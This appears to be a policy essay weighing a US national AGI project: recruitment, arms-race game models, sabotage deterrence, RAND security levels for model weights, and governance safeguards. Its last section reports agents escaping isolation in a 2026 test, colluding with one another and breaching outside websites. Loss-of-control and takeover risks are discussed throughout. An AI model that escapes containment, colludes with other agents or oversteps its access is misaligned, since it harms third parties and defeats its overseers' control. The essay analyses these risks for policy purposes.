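### How Los Alamos recruited

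Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, toured American universities in late 1942 and early 1943 to recruit physicists for a laboratory that did not yet exist. He could tell them little until they had agreed to come. He persuaded many of them by citing the danger of a German bomb and the chance to work beside the best people in their field. General Groves wanted to put the scientists in uniform. Robert Bacher, whom Oppenheimer badly wanted, wrote in his acceptance letter that it was also his resignation, effective the day the laboratory became military. Groves let the scientists remain civilians.

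Pay played little part in recruiting scientists for the Manhattan Project. Some technicians from industry earned more than young physicists with doctorates, but no private company was offering those physicists very high salaries to work on fission. The Army could also assign people. By 1945 about 1,800 drafted soldiers with technical training worked at Los Alamos, whereas a project today would have to rely on volunteers unless Congress brought back conscription.

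Officials also bent the rules on nationality and loyalty. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942, while the United States was at war with Italy. Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance over the objections of security officers who were worried about his communist friends. Similar exceptions would let a national project hire many foreign-born AI researchers it would otherwise exclude. They would also increase the risk of admitting spies. Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union, arrived with a British team that the Americans had let the British vet.

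### Mission and computing power

Supporters of a national project can reply that pay matters less than these comparisons suggest, because the best researchers want to do important work with the largest computers. The British institute and Los Alamos both support the claim about important work. Researchers who believed that AGI would decide a conflict with China, or that companies were building it recklessly, might well accept a large pay cut.

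Computing power would be a reason to join only if the government had more of it than the companies do. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity from SpaceX, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a research note for investors. That contract costs $15 billion a year, more than the entire project budget in the low case. A low-case project would offer researchers less money and probably less computing power. In the high case, the offer would be much better.

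Pay may also matter less to researchers who are already rich. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that Anthropic's employees and other holders had options worth $98 billion on paper in June 2026, about half of which they could already exercise. After a listing, eligible staff could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day and another 35 percent after the company's annual results. Someone with $20 million in the bank can afford to live on a federal salary. The options that people cannot yet exercise, worth about $48 billion on paper, still give them a reason to stay. Those who join the government while holding shares would also face the conflict-of-interest rules, though federal employees who must sell assets can often postpone the capital gains tax.

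### If AI does part of the research

The other reply is that the project may need far fewer people, because AI now does some of their work. Anthropic merges more than 80 percent of its production code through Claude, and its engineers ship eight times as much code per day as they did between 2021 and 2024. These are the company's own figures, which PitchBook repeated in a note about its value to investors. They measure the quantity of code, and useful results may not have grown as much.

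Suppose researchers spend half their time on code and AI takes over 80 percent of that work. That would save 40 percent of their time, so 600 people could do what 1,000 did before. They would spend most of their time choosing experiments and judging results, and people who are good at that are the hardest to hire. The project would need fewer recruits, but each would probably cost more.

Anthropic's workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK. Its revenue was booming and much of the hiring was probably in sales and support, so the figures don't rule out smaller research teams. They do show that automation has not yet let a leading developer get by with fewer people.

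Automated AI research could still reduce the number of researchers a government would need to hire. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to "close the loop", so that AI improves AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. This is his summary of a document written to attract investors, and Anthropic has not closed the loop. If it did, a government could perhaps run a frontier project with a few hundred cleared citizens. However, they would need Anthropic's model to do the research, so the government would depend on the company for automated researchers instead of human ones. It would still need people who could tell whether the automated research was sound and whether the systems were doing something their operators had not asked for.

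## Would a national project intensify the race?

A government with the money and researchers for a national AGI project would still have to deal with its rivals. Opponents think the project would turn commercial competition into a race between states that could leave even the winner worse off.

### The case for racing

Racing means speeding up one's own AI development, at some cost in caution, in order to get there before a rival. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose it but give a fair account of the argument for it, which has four premises:

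1. Someone could build AGI soon. If it were decades away, there would be little reason to hurry.
2. AGI would give whoever controlled it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. AI systems would do most of the work in the economy and speed up invention, and better technology would become military power.
3. It matters who wins. An authoritarian state could use such a lead to end free elections and make its rule permanent. Even a restrained rival with that much power would be a grave threat.
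4. A rival is racing, or soon will be.

Supporters add that AGI could cure diseases and raise living standards, so people would benefit from having it earlier. They also argue that safety researchers need powerful models to study and to help with the research, so slower AI development might also slow progress on safety.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt the second premise. They imagine AI improving through numbered levels, where a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A wide lead is hard to keep because rivals can steal a model's weights or train their own model on its answers, which costs less than developing the first model. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, which factories still have to build. They concede that one developer might pull away if automated researchers kept finding better algorithms, and today's systems don't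 provide enough evidence to settle whether that would happen.

### From announcement to escalation

If the US president announced a state programme to reach superintelligence before China, Chinese officials couldn't know what Washington would do with a decisive lead, but they could read what prominent Americans have written. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and imagined an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that such statements give China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security.

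Beijing might respond to a US national project by moving chips and researchers from companies into a project of its own. American officials would probably take this as proof that China had been racing all along. Fear can also lead a government to overestimate a rival's programme. According to a Foreign Policy article summarised by the news site Minval Politika, the US Air Force predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960. Washington sped up its own missile programme, but the prediction was wrong.

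If China couldn't match the American effort, it could try to steal the results. Katzke and Futerman argue that if spies can get into the project, China keeps pace and the United States gains little, but if they can't, China has a stronger reason to sabotage or attack it. As the pressure grew, officials on both sides would find it harder to justify spending months on safety tests.

A state project to reach superintelligence first would probably alarm Beijing more than the same amount of private spending, because Beijing would see it as a sign that the American government wanted military dominance, whereas companies mostly want customers. A supporter could still argue that private companies have already caused most of this alarm, since they spend far more than the Manhattan Project did and Chinese officials can see their data centres.

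### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of how competition reduces caution. A journal published it in 2016. The model has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams trying to build the first powerful AI.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ sets how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, a team can overtake a more capable one by cutting precautions.
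- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

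Suppose two teams have µ and *e* both equal to 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. Both begin with a safety level of 0.8, and one considers cutting its level by 0.01. This would raise its chance of winning by 0.01, and winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so it would gain 0.008. But it already has a 50 percent chance of winning, and in those cases its AI would be 0.01 more likely to fail, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger, so the team makes the cut. Its rival reasons the same way, and both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent.

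In general, teams without information settle on *s* = µ / (*e* × *n*), or on complete safety if that comes to 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
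|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Only their own | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

A national project could reduce the number of teams but increase the enmity between them. Suppose two hostile state projects, with enmity of 1, replaced five companies with enmity of 0.5. The risk would fall from 60 to 50 percent if nobody knew anyone's capability, and would hardly change if everyone knew everyone's. If the two states kept their enmity at 0.5, the risk would fall to zero without that knowledge and to 42 percent with it.

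Knowing more about capabilities raises the chance of disaster, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a stronger reason to take risks. Adding teams usually raises it too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. When µ, the importance of capability, is 4 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. It falls because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

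The percentages are not forecasts, and the model is better evidence that enmity matters than of how large its effect is. It assumes that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster, leaves out theft, sabotage and treaties, and gives every team the same enmity. A commenter in LessWrong's *ai arms race*, a collection of forum posts, objected that developers need some safety for their AI to work at all. This is true of ordinary faults, which customers notice, but less so of failures that appear only when a system becomes very powerful.

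### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

People who favour racing usually think of it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back if its rival does and to race if its rival races. The two games differ in whether a state would rather race alone or have nobody race.

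Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma and change three of its payoffs. They lower the payoff when both states race, because a race is dangerous. They also lower the payoff for racing alone, because a decisive advantage is doubtful, and raise the payoff for mutual restraint, because states could cooperate on safety.

| Payoffs to a state | Neither races | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race | Holding back pays if the rival's chance of doing so is above |
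|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racing view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | No level is enough |
| After the first change | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | No level is enough |
| After the second change | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | No level is enough |
| After the third change | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 11% |

The final column is calculated from the payoffs. In Katzke and Futerman's game, if the rival holds back with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 10*p* for holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) for racing. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is greater than 1/9.

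Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to rely only on the order of their payoffs. Even on that basis, their argument depends heavily on the third change. After only the first two changes, a state with the slightest doubt about its rival still does better by racing. Their argument therefore requires cooperation to bring benefits beyond avoiding a race.

Katzke and Futerman derive the trust dilemma from the racers' own premises. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, rivals would have reason to attack the project, and losing control of the system would be a mortal danger to the country that built it. The system would also put extreme power in a few hands at home. A state that raced alone could suffer any of these harms, so it should prefer that nobody race. Racing is therefore self-defeating under the premises used to justify it.

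A government that expected to overcome all three dangers would still rank racing alone first, and would again face a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, though their conclusion depends partly on it. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States stops. If it thinks the two outcomes are equally bad, it will go ahead unless a treaty brings the chance of China building one below 10 percent.

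They think inspectors could achieve something like this, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites could see. They would leave most AI out of the treaty, since its civilian and military uses look alike. Inspection has become harder since 2024, because companies now build some of the largest data centres for ordinary commercial models. An inspector could easily find a gigawatt site, but would need to see inside it to know what was being trained there.

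### War and loss of control

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, emphasise that the United States might lose a race it had started. They also think a race could cause a war, and that humans could lose control of the winning system. Two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the papers do not independently support each other.

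Katzke and Futerman describe how an American project might lead to war. If China feared that superintelligence would let the United States find and destroy China's nuclear forces, it might strike data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the project to avoid this danger. China might not know what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing either. The project might stay hidden, but it would probably be too big for that. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be too close for the Americans to slow down for safety.

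Rendall and colleagues are more sceptical about preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and cyberattacks might not stop a large programme. China and the United States also seem unlikely to attack a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and leaders might do so again if they saw a rival's AI improving itself very quickly. An AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous because of the island's chip factories. This account is more useful than a prediction of war because it shows that the danger would rise late, when a project seemed close to success.

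Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which players who fell behind in an AI race regularly attacked the leader. This is weaker evidence, because the players risked nothing by attacking.

On loss of control, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond to the claim that faster AI development also speeds up safety research. If AI development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next arrives. Many safety methods also depend on being able to stop development. A test showing that a model is dangerous is of little use to a government that will release its successor anyway. A supporter of racing could reply that better models make each month of safety research more productive. That may be true, but developers would also have to assign enough of those models to safety work, despite competitive pressure to use them on new capabilities.

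### Does a large lead buy time for caution?

Aschenbrenner argued that a "healthy lead" would let the United States give up some of its advantage to make AI safe. The race model partly supports him, because when every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2, and a lead of 1 gives complete safety. A programme that made the leading country more capable could therefore reduce the risk, provided its rival didn't respond.

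The main difficulty is how China would respond. If an American project led China to start its own, or to steal the American model weights, the American lead could shrink and hostility would grow. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner assumed the United States would reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and would then want to use its lead to work on safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment.

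American companies already lead, but the best Chinese models are only a few months behind, according to the Foreign Policy article. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei accepted that American developers could slow down by about the length of their lead, and he wanted to keep that lead as large as possible to give them "breathing room".

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough. None of them had a clear answer, and the policies they supported implied that a larger lead was always better. She thinks the cause is mainly psychological. Americans who know that China's models are behind still worry that it has a hidden advantage, or about its strength in other parts of the economy. If she is right, the need to get ahead first would always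 be a reason to postpone caution.

Even if her argument is right, a lead may still be useful, since a country that is behind would find it even harder to slow down. Her argument suggests a condition for a national project, though. Its founders could state in advance how large a lead would let them slow down and what they would do with the time. Without such a rule, officials would probably keep extending the lead instead of using it.

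### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to stop one another from racing by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt had chaired the 2021 AI commission; and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, which held that neither superpower would launch its nuclear weapons because the other could always retaliate.

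Under MAIM, a state that saw its rival getting close to superintelligence would first try covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. It could move on to open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the site. Since each state would expect this response, none would try to build superintelligence. To keep a crisis under control, the proposal also calls for states to make their warnings clear and build large data centres away from cities.

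*Superintelligence Strategy* argues strongly against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, on the grounds that rivals would try to stop it. It warns that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind, just as some people in the Cold War said they would be "better dead than Red". In the race model, that attitude is an enmity of 1 or more.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some promise in the plan but doubt that it would last. Sabotaging a data centre doesn't undo improvements in algorithms or chips, so a rival could eventually do the same work with smaller, more scattered computers. If developers learned to resist cyberattacks, missiles would be the only threat left, and a mistaken belief about what a data centre was training could then start a war. States would also have to agree that superintelligence is dangerous or decisive, since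 a leader who disagreed would not understand the warnings.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its AI lead into a permanent advantage, and that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway. On this view, MAIM would make an existing danger more predictable. The argument is persuasive for states that recognise the threat, but those states could still misjudge it.

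If MAIM is even partly correct, it is a problem for a national project. Gathering the government's best researchers, chips and model weights in one programme would give rivals a clearer target. Strong defences might then lead a frightened rival to use missiles instead of cyberattacks.

### Is China running an AGI project?

Public evidence suggests that China is not racing to build AGI, though the evidence has limits. American claims that it is, including the congressional commission's in 2024, have rested on little evidence from China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, studied China's public statements, its investment and how it concentrates resources, and found no support for the idea that it was in a race to AGI. They add that researchers still move between countries and that many advanced models have freely available weights, both of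 which would be unlikely in a real race between states.

Beijing's main AI plan, "AI Plus", concerns adoption. Released in August 2025, it aims for 70 percent use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, though it is unclear what the percentages measure. In October 2026 the Communist Party's leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines with 19 measures. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* lists among them wider use of AI in industry, technological self-reliance, and systems to monitor AI and respond to emergencies. The guidelines also discourage duplicate investment. This aim would suit a government that wanted to consolidate AI development, but it is also common in Chinese industrial policy.

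China's responses to American announcements have been mixed:

- In January 2025, the week Trump announced Stargate, the state-owned Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of finance for the AI industry over five years.
- In July 2025, three days after the White House published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.
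- The October 2026 guidelines came days after Trump created the Super Intelligence Force.

The bank's promise looks most like an attempt to match an American effort, but it was meant to support a whole industry, and officials must have started planning it before Stargate was announced. Timing alone doesn't show that the guidelines were a response either. More importantly, none of the American announcements launched a state AGI project, so nobody has seen how China would react to one.

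Recent Chinese statements suggest both more concern and more ambition. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a blog post, describes an article of 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, which warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slower development. Four days later, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails". The Chinese record of the meeting gives little detail.

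Chinese companies are also talking openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu, one of the leading developers, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, which would make them less worried about losing control and less likely to expect one company or country to dominate the rest.

Supporters of an American project can fairly reply that China's shortage of chips explains much of its restraint. Beijing might start racing once it has enough, and a smaller secret project could already exist. These are good reasons to watch for signs of a large Chinese project. China would probably have to take chips from its commercial developers, its leading researchers might stop publishing or travelling, and its companies might stop releasing their best model weights. If the American government started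 its own project before seeing such signs, it would risk provoking China to race.

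## Would a single project be safer?

Consolidation, which means gathering a country's frontier AI development into one project, would end the race between America's AI developers, whatever its effect on the race with China. Supporters think this would make accidents less likely. The project could also apply one safety standard to all its models and pool the money for safety research, and the state would have one set of model weights to guard instead of several.

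### Racing at home

A company that delays a model to test it for another month can lose customers to one that doesn't. Developers have allowed for this in their own rules. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that in 2025 Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A government project could set one list of abilities that would halt development if they appeared in a model, and no domestic competitor could gain by keeping a looser list.

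Having fewer projects would also reduce the chance of disaster, but how much depends on whether their failures are related. If five developers each had a 5 percent chance of losing control of a dangerous system, and their failures were unrelated, the chance of at least one failure would be 23 percent. But most developers use much the same methods, so their failures would probably be related. If the same flaw would cause all five to fail, the total risk would be close to 5 percent, and merging them would hardly reduce it. A merged project would also have more computing power than any of the five, and might reach a dangerous level of ability before safety researchers were ready.

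Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note. They expect a merger to reduce racing between American developers, but perhaps not by a lot, because teams inside the project could still compete and the government could regulate separate companies instead. Competition can also encourage safety, because companies scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference. However, customers notice when a model gives wrong answers, but not when it behaves well only during tests.

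Rival companies showed in the autumn of 2026 that they could agree on caution without merging. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the industry to "pace the frontier", Townhall recounts, and the heads of several companies backed Dario Amodei's call for slower gains in capability. But the industry also sought an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, and a single project wouldn't need that exemption. Townhall's columnist thinks the White House accord made the exemption unnecessary, but the accord covers controls and audits, not how fast companies train models.

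The argument that a merged project would have more money for safety is weaker. If five companies each spend $1 billion a year on safety, a merged project would start with $5 billion and could avoid paying for the same tests five times. But its leaders could decide to spend less. The companies also now pursue different lines of safety research without anyone planning it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a national project to keep a separate team for each line, because nobody knows which will work.

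Barnett and Scher oppose a national project but concede that it might make a later halt to development easier because fewer developers would have to agree. Hadshar and Davidson, however, argue that if the government had merged the companies to beat China, officials would find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment, even with a larger lead.

### RAND's five security levels

At least one model that was among the most capable of its time has already leaked irreversibly. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and defines five security levels by the attackers each could probably stop.

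| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, more than a password to log in |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on central servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Software that makes copying difficult, several people to approve sensitive access, two independent layers of security |
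| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading states | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The limit on outgoing data works because weights are large and a model's answers are small. If the hardware let only one megabyte a second leave the building, a thief would need 23 days to send out two terabytes of weights, and the guards might notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits incredibly useful, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

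At SL5, the highest security level, the developer would keep weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for copies that customers were using. Even people with permission to enter could not carry out large amounts of data. The developer would make its own software and hardware or buy them from extremely reliable suppliers, and it would give personal protection to executives and staff who handled sensitive material. Security would come before convenience, so an engineer couldn't plug in an outside device to repair a failed system. RAND's researchers concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that fully achieving it would probably require help from the national security agencies.

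The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a developer had to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) partly updates the earlier verdict. It describes SL5 sites that companies or governments could build now, with proven technology, to run finished models. The sites would have few outside connections, fixed software, very restricted access, and data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. Intelligence analysts could use a finished AGI under those conditions, but its developers would find them much harder to work under because they constantly change their software and need to run new experiments.

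Guarding the weights would also not protect the methods used to build the models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal the know-how behind better models. A spy could learn some of it from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. A merger would bring every company's best methods within reach of the same staff. Managers could tell each team only what it needed to know, as General Groves did, but researchers who can't discuss their work with colleagues would probably progress more slowly.

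### One target or five

Suppose each of five companies has a 10 percent chance of losing its best weights to a foreign state in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one company loses them is 41 percent. A single project with the same protection would have a 10 percent chance.

Hadshar and Davidson expect foreign states to attack a single project harder and earlier, which would leave it less time to prepare. In this example the merger would still help unless the extra attacks quadrupled the chance of theft. But the government could also help all five companies cut their risk to 2 percent each, which would bring the total to about 10 percent, the same as for the merged project.

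The security argument depends largely on whether the state can protect several companies as well as one. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why it couldn't, though they say they aren't security experts. They add that some weaknesses grow with size, since a very large project has more people and buildings to watch. They conclude that a merger would be more likely to keep model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the resources and the strongest motive to steal them. This seems right, but keeping weights from terrorists and criminals would still be a considerable gain.

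The government has begun to help companies without merging them. In June 2026 Trump told national security agencies to guard frontier models and the data centres that run them, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The federal standards agency NIST has drafted an analysis of threats as a basis for security guidelines, which the law-firm alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* summarises. Others have proposed ways to go further:

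- Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national research programme that would let the government and industry adopt SL5 if it became strategically necessary.
- IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* calls for a common standard that would start with today's best practice and rise in stages.
- A task force with more than 50 participants, including AI developers, chip suppliers and security officials, is writing a standard for SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

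The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) found that no federal agency was responsible for leading the response to an attack on AI data centres, because the industry lacks official status as critical infrastructure. A national project would have an agency in charge from the start, but the government could also give the job to an existing agency now, without a national project. Either way, the builders would need to plan the sites and order the hardware years ahead.

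Governments have also failed to protect secrets. Besides the Soviet spies at Los Alamos, RAND's researchers cite press reports from 2017 about secrets lost by the National Security Agency and hacking tools stolen from the CIA. In May 2017, attackers used one of the NSA's stolen tools in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Companies have done no better, and the same researchers cite hackers who accessed Google's source code and, in 2022, Microsoft's.

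### A tentative verdict against merging

Hadshar and Davidson can't tell whether a merger would widen the American lead over China. Pooled computing power would speed up the work, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it down, and China might respond with a merger of its own. They are more confident that power would become more concentrated. Without competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best systems to the public, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. The government could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, but a later government could end that policy, whereas companies in a competitive market have to sell to survive.

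They conclude that nobody should be confident that a merger would be good. Their best guess is that it would do more harm than good, because of the concentration of power. They also list the main ways they could be wrong:

- The state may be unable to secure several projects well enough.
- Regulation may fail to restrain racing between companies.
- China may be unable to speed up much, so that the American lead grows and the pressure to race falls.
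- Someone may find a reliable way to limit a single project's power.
- Losing control of AI, or letting dangerous technology spread, may matter more than concentrated power.
- A good version of a single project may prove easier to achieve than good regulation.
- Merging may turn out to be inevitable.

Much of the dispute depends on how likely people think a loss of control is. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent. Aaron Scher said on TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that superintelligence built with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), Naam says he wants many competing developers to check one another's systems, but would reconsider if he believed that a single model could pose a material risk of extinction. Someone who believes that has a reason to prefer fewer projects, although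 Scher would prefer none at all.

Hadshar and Davidson also reject the argument that people should help shape a merger soon because one is inevitable. Rising costs will push some developers out, but a second developer can still make money if the market is worth more than twice the cost of training. Officials can get closely involved without a merger, through contracts and partnerships. If one company pulled far ahead by automating its research, the government could make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model.

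They consider the quality of the arrangement more important than the number of projects. They suggest that a central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share near-state-of-the-art models with companies that would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, the companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

### A project that could stop itself

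Hastings-Woodhouse proposes institutions to make a single project less dangerous. Any technical worker who suspected imminent danger could have a designated colleague halt a training run. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, so it couldn't manipulate them. Keeping the run halted would require approval from increasingly senior people, with a board making the final decision. The president could also order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse cites Toyota's factories, where any worker on the production line can stop it. She acknowledges that a saboteur could misuse the power to halt training, which is one reason to require senior approval for long pauses.

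The board would consist mainly of civilian technical experts, and Congress would make its decisions binding. Before each important step, the technical teams would present a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its next use. A supermajority of the board would have to accept the case at four kinds of checkpoint:

1. before a large training run begins;
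2. after the initial training, before the teams refine the model;
3. before anyone uses the model inside the project;
4. before the model gets access to more data, computers or other systems.

Teams would report on dangerous abilities at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a listed ability appeared. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, the American system for sending urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. Employees who disagreed with a safety decision could have someone else argue their case anonymously.

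Auditors would check whether staff followed the rules, and a separate team would work only on estimating risk. The people tracking Chinese progress would be separate from those building AGI, because the builders could gain from exaggerating that progress. The board would have to approve a plan for using AI in the project's own research, including a limit on how much AI could speed up the work. If AI made research 30 times faster, supervisors might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it.

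Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A project that followed her rules would therefore probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. This makes the design credible as a safety plan, but a government that had spent $100 billion a year to get ahead of China would face great pressure to overrule the board.

### Seven ways to fail

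Barnett and Scher list seven ways in which a US national project could fail, roughly in the order they might happen:

1. China overtakes the United States.
2. Terrorists or hostile states obtain dangerous AI.
3. Rivals turn to sabotage or war.
4. Chips run short, or current training methods stop producing progress.
5. The project loses control of its AI, either because alignment is too hard or because developers rush.
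6. Superintelligence doesn't bring a decisive strategic advantage, for example because it can't overcome nuclear deterrence.
7. Leaders abuse their power, or can't use the technology because people fear such abuse.

If the project had a 90 percent chance of avoiding each of the seven failures, and the chances were independent, it would avoid all of them less than half the time. In reality, some failures would make others more likely, and running into a technical limit would do much less harm than a war.

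Barnett and Scher also rate the risks of four possible futures. One of these risks is "lock-in", a harmful order that nobody can undo, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
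| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgments, not measurements. By these ratings, a national project would be safer than private development only against misuse, because one owner could apply safeguards everywhere and keep dangerous models from spreading. The risk of losing control is rated high in both cases.

### The escapes of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 offers evidence on whether consolidation would prevent accidents. According to *The Few Dominating AI Could Wield Insane Concentration Of Power, Researcher Warns* (Burg and Jekielek, 2026), OpenAI had given its agents an impossible task and relaxed some of its usual safety protocols. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and at least 700 worked together to break out. Burg and Jekielek write that agents also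 breached websites of research institutions and government agencies in a series of incidents that year.

An SL5 network might have contained the agents, since it would have given them no route to outside systems. But OpenAI had also meant to isolate them. RAND's security levels are mainly meant to prevent the theft of model weights, and a developer could protect its weights well and still make mistakes in its own tests. Burg and Jekielek do not show that pressure from rivals led OpenAI to relax its protocols, and a state project with a deadline could relax its protocols too.

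A single owner could have changed every team's testing rules as soon as the first escape came to light. Instead, companies disclosed some incidents weeks or months late, so rivals had less chance to learn from them. A law requiring prompt reporting could fix much of this without a merger.

The incidents also show how outsiders can help inform the public. Hugging Face was an independent company with no duty to protect OpenAI's reputation, and employees across the industry could sign a public letter about what had happened. Staff of a classified project might go to prison for discussing a similar escape in public, and officials could keep it secret unless the victim spoke up.

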